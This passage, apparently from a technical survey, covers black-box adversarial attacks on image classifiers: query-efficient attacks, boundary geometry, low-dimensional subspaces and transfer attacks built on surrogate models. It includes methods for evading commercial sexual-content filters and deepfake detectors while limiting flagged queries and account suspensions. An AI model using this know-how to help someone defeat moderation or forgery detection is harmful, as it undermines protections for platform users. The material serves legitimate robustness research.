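The table shows the share of 1,000 targeted attacks that succeeded. The L-infinity limit was 0.2 for ImageNet and 0.03 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Target network | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
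|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 38.9% |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

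GuidedRay's lead is largest on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet its lead is small after 5,000 queries, and the limit of 0.2 is generous, because it lets every number in the image change by 51 levels, which is easy to see. With 30 photographs of the desired class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose considerably, to 77.4% within 5,000 queries. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial inputs, GuidedRay succeeded 5.7% of the time within the same number of queries, and HopSkipJump 1.2%.

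### When some queries cost more than others

All these figures count every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for the systems that attackers have most reason to evade, such as filters for pornography or malware. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs next to nothing, but each picture that the filter flags brings the account closer to suspension. They propose counting the two separately:

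cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the price of any query, and c_flagged is the much higher price added when a query is flagged. In a label-only attack, every query on the original label's side of the boundary is flagged. The table shows the median number of queries per image needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or L-infinity distance of 8/255 on ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so Debenedetti and colleagues treated each photograph's own class as the one the filter flags.

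| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 |

The filter flags at least half of every attack's queries, and the attacks rank the same in both columns. The ranking changes once the attacker redesigns the attacks to avoid flags. About half the queries in a binary search land on the flagged side. The attacker can instead start from the wrong-label side and move toward the original in small steps, stopping at the first flag. If the line has 10,000 steps, this may take thousands of queries, but only one is flagged, whereas a binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about 7 are flagged. This is equivalent to the old puzzle of finding the highest floor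 from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. With two eggs, which correspond to two flags, the attacker can take 100 large steps and then 100 small ones, for at most 200 queries.

This trick works well for OPT because OPT spends nearly all its queries measuring distances. It cut OPT's flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, moving OPT from the least efficient attack in the table to ahead of both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. The trick does little for HopSkipJump's probes, because the attacker can't predict which side of the decision boundary each one will land on. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replaced the probes with OPT's distance measurements, which cut HopSkipJump's flagged queries from 953 to about 610, the fewest of any L2 attack they tested.

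In exchange, each of these attacks makes more than a million unflagged queries per image. By these figures, the modified HopSkipJump is better than the original only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as at least 3,300 unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either version could be better. The benefit is much clearer for RayS, where searching in small steps, and stopping early once the distance has improved enough, reduced flagged queries from 244 to 103 and added only about 200 unflagged ones.

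They also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. Ordinary RayS triggered 172 flags per picture to reach a median L-infinity distance of 32/255, and the modified version triggered 79. A change of that size is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under a rule like that, an attacker who moved to a new account after every seven flags would need 25 accounts for one picture with ordinary RayS and 12 with the modified version. This count assumes that the provider doesn't also search for suspicious sequences of queries.

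## Flat boundaries and low-dimensional weak directions

The probe formula for HopSkipJump assumes that the boundary is flat. It also implies that an attacker needs far fewer probes if they know a small subspace (all the changes that can be made by combining a few directions) that contains most of the boundary's normal. Measurements on trained networks support the flatness assumption fairly well. They also show that an image's weak directions, those in which a small change crosses the boundary, tend to lie in such subspaces.

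### How flat the boundary is

The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. In d dimensions, each boundary point has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured them for LeNet and NiN, two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature along a direction v of length 1 as

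κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

Here F is the difference between the two competing scores, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero.

Deep networks can also have curved decision boundaries. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that with random weights, the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For trained networks, *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls the evidence mixed, because some researchers have reported highly curved regions between classes.

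The few curved directions matter more to an attacker than the many flat ones. Fawzi and colleagues found the directions in which the decision boundary curves most near 100 training images, then ranked the directions these images had in common. The boundary also curved strongly along the top-ranked directions near images they had not used. The first 200 directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions. Random noise has about 0.25 of its length in any subspace of that size. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length in this subspace on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, while the difference between two photographs had about 0.10. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) interprets the curved directions as the features a network uses to tell classes apart. The network's scores hardly change along the flat directions, even when the perturbation is large.

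Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for weak directions around individual CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, then the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. On an ordinarily trained network, a change of L2 size 0.25 along the first direction cut accuracy from 95% to 1.9%. A change of the same size along the tenth cut it to 10.5%, and doubling the size brought accuracy to zero along each of the first ten directions. Random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances. These results count against an early suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial inputs are isolated pockets in the space of images.

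Paiton and colleagues also found more curvature in these subspaces than in random ones. The boundary is therefore almost flat along a random probe, because most of the probe's length lies in flat directions. Probes confined to weak directions encounter more curvature, so an attacker may have to make them smaller.

### When flatness helps the attacker

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs, moves the boundary further from the images, but Paiton and colleagues found that it also flattens the boundary. A flatter boundary helps an attacker who estimates a normal, because its normals at different points are more nearly parallel.

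*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The white-box attack DeepFool needed an L2 distance of 3.618 on the adversarially trained network and 0.209 on the ordinary one, a ratio of about 17. For label-only attacks, the ratio was lower and rose with the number of queries.

That lower ratio is weak evidence about flatness. After few queries, a label-only attack is still far from the best boundary point on either network, which can lower the ratio whatever the boundary's shape. Comparing two label-only attacks gives stronger evidence. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained one. DeepFool, which treats the network as linear at each step,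 converged in a median of two steps on the adversarially trained network and four on the ordinary one. Even so, for the same number of queries, the label-only attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the adversarially trained network.

### What a random subspace costs

Suppose that an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary and that the attacker may only use changes from a random m-dimensional subspace. The part of the normal that lies in this subspace has a length of about √(m/d). A step of length t within the subspace therefore brings the image at most t·√(m/d) closer to the boundary, and the shortest step that crosses it has length

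r · √(d/m)

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this also holds approximately for boundaries with small enough curvature, and their estimates closely matched measurements on several networks. For a single random direction and a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor √(d/m) is about 388, which explains why networks tolerate random noise so much better than adversarial perturbations. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it is only 10.

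Small random subspaces thus contain adversarial perturbations, but the smallest of these are much larger than the smallest in the full space. An attacker wants a small subspace where the ratio of these two sizes is close to 1.

### Viable subspaces

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out which subspaces have this property. They consider a two-class classifier that computes a number f(x) and answers "positive" if f(x) is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The attacker wants to turn positives into negatives. The fooling rate of a subspace V, written FR(V; ε), is the share of positive inputs that the attacker can make negative by adding a vector from V with L2 norm at most ε. The attacker may choose a different vector for each input.

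Two quantities determine how high the fooling rate must be. The first is the margin, m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖, which for a linear classifier is the distance to the boundary. The second is alignment, the length of the unit gradient's projection onto V. Alignment is 1 if V contains the gradient and 0 if V is perpendicular to it. Dohmatob and colleagues call V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if the alignment is at least α for all but a fraction δ of the positive inputs.

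The bound also needs two conditions on f. Its gradient must have length at least β for all but a share γ of the inputs, and must change by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for any ε up to αβ/L,

FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

where P is the share of positive inputs with a margin that small. If V is random, the bound applies to the average fooling rate.

The attacker takes a step of length ε in the direction within V that lowers f fastest. If the gradient stayed constant, f would fall by at least αε‖∇f‖. Changes in the gradient along the way can reduce this decrease by up to Lε²/2, but the limit on ε keeps the reduction to at most half. The step therefore succeeds on every input whose margin is at most αε/2, apart from the exceptions counted in δ and γ. With ε = 1, this guarantees success for margins up to 0.45 when the alignment α is 0.9, but only up to 0.05 when α is 0.1.

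This is only a lower bound, so it does not show that poorly aligned subspaces fail. Dohmatob and colleagues also proved that, for convex f, the fooling rate is at most P(m(x) ≤ αε) if the alignment never exceeds α, but trained networks are not convex in general.

A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about √(k/d), the same factor as before. For k = 300 and d = 3,072, this is 0.31, and the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.26 with more than 95% probability.

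A better subspace exists if the gradients at different inputs point in related directions. To find it, one computes the unit gradient at many inputs and takes the covariance matrix of these gradients. The matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the gradients vary along it. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, because every gradient has length 1. Let s be the sum of the k largest. On average, then, at least a share s of a gradient's squared length lies in the subspace of the top k eigenvectors. Few gradients can fall far below this average, so the subspace is viable for any α below √s, with

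δ = (1 − s) / (1 − α²)

If the top 300 eigenvalues added up to 0.9, the alignment would be at least 0.7 for at least 80% of inputs. The theorem does not establish that the eigenvalues are this concentrated, so that has to be measured for each network.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a LeNet trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 8. In all cases, the measured fooling rate of random subspaces stayed above the bound. They also computed the covariance matrix from 1,000 inputs and found that its largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. Perturbing separate test inputs along the top eigenvector alone gave a fooling rate that rose quickly with ε. These are small problems, with 784 dimensions and two classes, and the eigenvectors come from the target's gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot compute.

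### What a good subspace does for the probes

Alignment matters in the same way for a label-only attacker who estimates the normal from probes. If all the probes lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the attacker estimates only the part of the normal inside that subspace. The estimate's cosine with the full normal then equals the probe formula's cosine for k dimensions times the alignment. The table shows the result for 100 probes and a CIFAR-10 image, assuming a flat boundary.

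| Where the probes lie | Alignment | Cosine with the normal |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 dimensions | 1 | 0.14 |
| Random subspace, 300 dimensions | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Subspace of 300 dimensions that follows the model | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| LeNet's 200 shared curved directions | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The random subspace brings no gain. The estimate within it is about three times as accurate, but the subspace holds less than a third of the normal, and the two effects cancel. The same happens in random subspaces of any size, so reducing the number of dimensions helps only when the reduction follows the structure of the model. The well-aligned subspace helps a great deal, because reaching its cosine of 0.38 in the full space would take about 800 probes.

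The last row uses the LeNet measurements by Fawzi and colleagues and assumes an alignment of 0.64 for every image. The small subspace limits the cosine to 0.64 however many probes the attacker sends, so beyond about 2,800 probes the full space gives the better estimate.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, ran nearly the same comparison on a real network, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They confined the score-based attack from *Prior Convictions* to random subspaces and allowed it 2,000 queries per image. With 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, roughly the same as with all 3,072. The number of queries it used barely changed beyond 500 dimensions.

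### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many images. It corresponds to a one-dimensional viable subspace, so it requires a direction that is weak almost everywhere.

According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), the relation between the normals at different images only partly explains why such a direction exists. Normals near the data roughly span a subspace, but it typically has more dimensions than there are classes. If the boundary were flat, a subspace that large would guarantee only that large universal perturbations exist. Smaller ones fool real networks, which the paper attributes to curvature. Where the boundary bends towards many images along the same direction, one change in that direction can move all of them across it.

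Dohmatob and colleagues offer another route, which needs no gradients. If the positive inputs fill a ball evenly, almost all of them lie close to its surface when the dimension is high. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of one tenth of the ball's radius in any direction moves more than 99% of them outside the ball. They extend the result to other bounded regions, but photographs do not fill a region evenly, so it is unclear how far the result applies to image classifiers.

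### Smooth changes

Without the target's gradients, an attacker can use what is known about photographs to guess a subspace. Most of a photograph's recognisable content is in its broad, smooth patterns, and JPEG compression relies on this. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that convolutional networks should be most sensitive to the same patterns. They wrote each perturbation as a sum of waves, as JPEG does, and kept only the lowest eighth of the frequencies horizontally and vertically. This leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or 1 in 64.

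Guo and colleagues first checked how much this restriction hinders a white-box attack on ResNet-50. The attack still succeeded on every image, but its average squared error was 2.5 times as large, which corresponds to perturbations about 1.6 times as long. By the formula √(d/m), a random subspace of this size should make them about 8 times as long. If the boundary is roughly flat, a factor of 1.6 implies an alignment of about 0.6, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace. The attack failed more often when restricted to fewer dimensions, succeeding on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and on only 56% with 147.

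The same idea made two black-box attacks cheaper:

- The untargeted Boundary Attack needed a median of 1,128 queries instead of 4,020 to bring the L2 distance below 12.27. Some of this gain has nothing to do with smoothness, because the new version also used one query per round where the old one used two.
- The targeted attack with natural evolution strategies needed a median of 12,444 queries instead of 22,389, and succeeded on 98.6% of images instead of 94.7%. It kept a quarter of the dimensions.

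Guo and colleagues also tried the low-frequency Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision, using only the service's top label. They changed the label of a dog photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up", and after about 1,000 queries the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive. The ordinary Boundary Attack had not reached an acceptably small perturbation after 8,000 queries. This comparison used only one image, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

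Low frequencies work for some reason other than having fewer dimensions. Guo and colleagues cite later experiments in which perturbing only the high frequencies did not bring the same benefit. Consistent with this, the ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress in their own tests when the target compressed each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. The low-frequency version still succeeded, presumably because compression removes mostly fine detail.

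### Attacks with nine numbers per colour

*Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) describes a much smaller family of perturbations, made with a 3 by 3 convolution filter. The filter is a grid of nine weights that replaces each pixel value with a weighted sum of that value and its eight neighbours, as sharpening and edge-finding filters do. Warnecke and Rieck add the filtered picture to the original, so the perturbation varies with the picture even though the weights are fixed. They choose the weights using white-box access to one network and up to 3,000 images. After that, an attack takes a single pass over the picture and no queries.

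They tested the filters on VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with 5,000 images. The reported success rates of 3 by 3 filters are between 30% and 80% in the abstract, but between 45% and 94% in the introduction. Most of the results are for large perturbations, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which changes a typical pixel value by about 25 levels out of 255. That is about twice the L-infinity limit of 0.05 common in tests of query attacks, and Warnecke and Rieck acknowledge that the changes are easier to see at this strength.

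A filter has so few weights that it can capture little that is specific to one network. At this strength, a filter made for one of the three networks fooled each of the others 69% to 102% as often as that network's own filter did. At 30 decibels, where a typical value changes by about 8 levels, the ResNet-50 filter was only half as effective on the other two networks as their own filters. When the 5 by 5 filter for ResNet-50 succeeded at 30 decibels, the resulting label was "window screen" 39% of the time, as if the filter had laid a fine mesh over the picture.

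### Directions borrowed from other networks

An attacker who has other networks can use their gradients as search directions. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the random directions with the gradients of up to nine other networks, recalculated at every step for the image under attack. These subspaces contained more of the target network's gradient than random ones with the same number of dimensions, and the attack failed less often. In the final method, which uses AlexNet and several VGG networks, the median number of queries fell from 266 to 60 and the failure rate from 1.2% to 0.3%.

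Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, begin with a general argument for why small subspaces should suffice for an attack. An image affects the loss only through the network's scores, one for each of C classes, so the loss gradient at any image lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. The argument is sound, but an attacker can make little use of it, because the subspace differs from image to image and depends on weights the attacker cannot see.

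The attack therefore learns its directions from a surrogate model. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradients on about 9,000 images and uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The attacker then feeds short random lists into the reconstructing half of the autoencoder and uses the outputs as probes in an existing attack such as HopSkipJump.

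The gains vary considerably with the target. On a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, HopSkipJump took about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66% with an L2 limit of 2, and the new version took fewer than 1,000. The median L2 distance on this network fell from 2.64 to 0.82, but on a network that identifies cars it fell only from 2.94 to 2.51. The autoencoder can be trained on images unlike the target's. One trained on photographs of faces still reduced the median distance from 1.81 to about 0.75 against a bird classifier trained from scratch.

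Liu and colleagues also tried principal component analysis in place of the autoencoder. This method finds the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, much as in Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem, but the attack did only about as well as plain HopSkipJump, which is also the result the probe formula gives for a random subspace. This fits the linear theory poorly and suggests that a fixed set of directions from one network can be a poor guide to another. It does not refute the theorem, which concerns the target's own gradients, and 9,024 components are far more than a few leading directions. Yan and colleagues needed only a handful of borrowed directions, but they computed them afresh for the image they were attacking, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same principal components for every image.

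## Attacks built on one model and used on another

An attacker with a good surrogate model can craft an adversarial image without querying the target. The provider then receives only that image, not the many near-identical images that a query attack sends.

First the attacker downloads or trains a surrogate for the same task as the target. Then they look for the change that raises the surrogate's loss the most while staying within the limit. The basic method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

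x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each number within ε of its original value. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255 with ε set to 16/255, so a number that moves in the same direction at every step ends exactly ε from its original value.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Anyone can download a network that recognises the ImageNet classes, but a provider's private classifier may have no public equivalent. The attacker can then train a surrogate on the target's own labels, as Papernot and colleagues did. For one of their attacks on MetaMind's network, they started with just 100 digits, ten of each, drawn with a laptop trackpad. They then repeated three steps:

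1. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled pictures.
3. For each picture, compute the gradient of the surrogate's score for the recorded label. Move every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the gradient's sign, and add the result to the collection as a new picture.

The third step doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates learned little from it. The gradient step places new pictures where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which helps locate the target's boundary.

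The resulting surrogate labelled only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's network. Even so, MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial digits made on the surrogate. A surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST digits was more accurate, at 81.2%, but its adversarial digits were misclassified only slightly more often, at 84.24%. The perturbations were large, up to 0.3 per pixel (about 77 levels out of 255), though people could still read the digits. In a similar test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy was at least as useful to the attacker as two with about 71%. A surrogate therefore needs a boundary like the target's but doesn't need to be especially accurate.

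Papernot and colleagues compared nine surrogate designs. The share of adversarial digits that transferred ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best surrogate had the same design as the target. They nevertheless concluded that the surrogate's design has a limited effect.

Doubling the collection every round soon requires a large number of queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* uses reservoir sampling, which after the first σ rounds makes new pictures from only κ randomly chosen ones per round. This lowers the number of queries over ρ rounds from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ), where n is the number of starting pictures. With 100 starting pictures, six rounds and 400 new pictures in each round after the third, the attacker needs 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

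### Ways to raise transfer

An attack that takes ten plain steps on ResNet-50 fools that network on 99.6% of Wang and colleagues' pictures, but fools three other convolutional networks on only 29% on average. An attack that takes one large step fools ResNet-50 on 49% of pictures and the other three on 45%. The ten-step attack evidently overfits to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share. Each method below tries to prevent this by changing one part of the calculation.

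**Momentum** changes the gradient. The attacker keeps a running total

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓ L(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(x_t, y)‖₁

and takes each step according to the sign of g_{t+1}. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step equal weight. A direction that recurs from step to step builds up in the total, while one that appears only once has little effect. Later methods also average gradients from points around the current picture. Some, such as MEF, look for a region where the loss stays high in all directions, so that a small difference between surrogate and target matters less.

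**Random input transformations** change the picture given to the surrogate. The first such attack, DI, randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to full size before computing each gradient. The perturbation must then work at many sizes and positions, which makes it harder to exploit the exact way the surrogate processes individual pixels. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that DI combined with momentum had an average success rate of 73.0% against the leading defences and baseline models from a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. This was 6.6 points above the competition's winning attack, which also used momentum. BSR, a newer attack, cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

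An ensemble attack uses several surrogates instead of one. The attacker averages their losses or scores and follows the gradient of the average, so a direction that works on only one surrogate contributes little to the average.

**Losses on intermediate features** replace the usual loss with a distance, d(f_l(x_t), f_l(x)), between the surrogate's features at layer l for the altered image and for the original. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023) that the output layer is often specific to one model, while intermediate layers compute more general features. Early versions disturbed all features equally, but later ones such as FIA and BFA give more weight to the features that matter most for the decision.

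An attacker can also modify the surrogate. DRA, for example, fine-tunes it so that its gradients point towards pictures less typical of the original class. The best surrogate may depend on how the target was trained. *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones.

### Success rates in 2026

Wang and colleagues' benchmark is the most complete recent comparison. The table shows its untargeted success rates for 1,000 adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The rates are averages over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), all undefended.

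| Attack | What it changes | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing (plain repeated steps) | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient: momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| MEF | Gradient: search for flat regions | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| DI | Input: resizing and padding | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| BSR | Input: shuffled and rotated blocks | 94.4% | 77.1% |
| OPS | Input: transformations and random perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% |
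| FIA | Loss: weighted features | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| BFA | Loss: refined feature weights | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| DRA | Surrogate: fine-tuning | 96.5% | 82.0% |

The best attacks now fool most undefended networks without querying them. The perturbation limit of 16/255, about 0.063, is somewhat larger than the 0.05 common in tests of query attacks. The success rates also count any wrong label, including mistakes the target would have made on the original picture. Such mistakes can't add much to the rate for ViT, because the plain attack's rate there was only 7.5%.

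Every attack in the table does worse on transformers, though the gap is small for OPS. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), which proposes testing attacks on 18 models, finds that pictures made on transformers usually transfer best, while those made on other networks transfer poorly to transformers.

For their ensemble attacks, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 and the three convolutional targets together as surrogates, so the transformers are the only undefended networks left for measuring transfer. Simple averaging over the four surrogates fooled the transformers on 54.4% of pictures, compared with 22.8% for momentum on ResNet-50 alone. The results give only limited support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that more elaborate ways of combining surrogates beat simple averaging. Three of the elaborate methods scored between 54% and 55% on the transformers and another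 scored 40%, although MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate's weights, reached 71%.

Targeted transfer is much harder, even with 300 steps instead of ten. The success rate for OPS fell to 24.3% on convolutional targets and 23.2% on transformers, and BFA succeeded less than 4% of the time on either. Averaging over four surrogates, which helped a lot in the untargeted test, succeeded less than 1% of the time on every transformer. The best targeted attack was L2T, which learns at each step which transformations to combine. Using only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it got convolutional targets to give the chosen label 82.8% of the time and transformers 73.7%.

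### How earlier tests exaggerated progress

Many reported improvements came from unequal comparisons. An attack that transforms the picture at random can average the gradients of several transformed copies at each step, which raises transfer but takes more computation. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers had compared newer attacks using several copies with DI using only one. When every attack used the same number of copies, DI, the earliest of the group, beat all the later ones tested.

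Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. DEM, which is roughly DI with several copies, fooled the transformers on 65% of pictures, compared with 51% for Admix and 38% for SI, two well-known successors of DI. The newest attacks in the table beat DEM, but Wang and colleagues warn that many recent gains depend on extra computation, and their tables don't show how much each attack used.

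An attack's reported advantage also depends on which other attacks it is compared with. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations through the internal representation of an image generator. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reports an average success rate of 86.5% on ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, 13.7 points higher than the best competing attack in its tests. OPS reached 94.8% on the same kinds of transformer in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, though the conditions may have differed.

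Several other habits made attacks look stronger or cheaper than they were:

- Some researchers tested only on convolutional networks, the easier targets for a convolutional surrogate.
- Some used old weights for the ResNet family. The torchvision software library now supplies weights from training with stronger data augmentation, and networks with these weights are harder to fool.
- Some kept adversarial pictures as unrounded numbers. A real attacker usually has to save them in an ordinary image format, which can remove part of a carefully computed change.
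- Most researchers relied on a single L-infinity limit to judge how visible a change was. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the same limit, almost all transfer attacks altered pictures more noticeably than the plain iterative attack, according to five measures of visibility.

The number of steps can also make results misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that extra steps sometimes made momentum attacks less successful, so they recommend plotting success against the number of steps.

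### Deepfake detectors and the choice of surrogate

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much transfer depends on the pairing of surrogate and target, which a benchmark with one surrogate can't show. They trained 60 networks to detect faces altered or generated by AI, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one kind of manipulation, and the fifth covered all four.

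Mamede and colleagues used each of 60 detectors to alter 2,000 fake pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59. This gave 3,540 pairs of detectors for each of two attacks. The first was a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack. The second, CW-EOT, averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. An attack succeeded when a detector that had recognised the original fake classified the altered version as authentic.

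Each attack fooled the detector it was built on more than 99% of the time. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when surrogate and target shared a property, after Mamede and colleagues adjusted for the other properties.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
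| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

No single kind of similarity between models is best for every attack. Shared pretraining has the clearest practical consequence, because many developers start from the same public weights. An attacker who also starts from them gains an advantage without knowing anything about the target's later training.

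The low averages also understate the risk to a detector. If a picture counts as vulnerable when either attack, built on any of the other 59 detectors, makes the target misclassify it, the average success rate is 96.37%. It is still 64.48% after excluding every surrogate that shares the target's design or whose training data include all of the target's. Mamede and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which surrogate to use. Trying both attacks with every remaining surrogate would take up to 60 queries per picture, or 80 if the target was trained on all four kinds of manipulation.

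Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, and many of the detectors were weak outside their own kind of manipulation. When tested on all four kinds, they scored a random fake above a random authentic picture only about 75% of the time on average. Even so, results varied so much between pairs that one failed transfer is little evidence of a target's robustness. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing a model with both similar and dissimilar surrogates, where similarity is judged by how the networks respond internally to the same inputs, but it gives no measurements of how well this works.

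### Classifiers with hand-designed features

*Transferability in Machine Learning* had already found that attacks can transfer to decision trees and other simple classifiers that are not neural networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether hand-designed features protect such classifiers. They used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide a picture into small cells and record how strongly edges run in each direction. HOG discards much of the fine detail, so it might also discard an adversarial perturbation.

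Hsain and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 images on a VGG-16 network and passed the images' HOG features to four classical classifiers and a small neural network. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, lost 14.4%.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on the classifiers' training pictures. One classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, labelled 74.3% of those pictures correctly but only 33.4% of unfamiliar pictures in cross-validation. The attack lowered its accuracy on the training pictures to 31.0%, but some of that drop may reflect the loss of memorised answers. A linear version gives better evidence because it had memorised little, scoring 42.0% on its training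 pictures and 41.3% in cross-validation. The attack still lowered its accuracy to 27.4%. Hsain and colleagues used only one surrogate, didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds, and didn't test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much the direction of the perturbation mattered.

The one-step attack beat the ten-step attack in all 32 tests on classical classifiers. It also transferred better to AlexNet, and Wang and colleagues' plain attacks show the same pattern on ImageNet. Overfitting to the surrogate explains all three results without any special role for HOG features, although Hsain and colleagues present the result on classical classifiers as a reversal of the usual order among neural networks.

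### Combining a surrogate with queries

A transferred picture may fail, and an attacker who relies only on transfer has no way to correct it. An attacker who relies only on queries can keep improving the picture but starts with little idea of where to search. Hybrid attacks use the surrogate for a first guess and queries to improve it.

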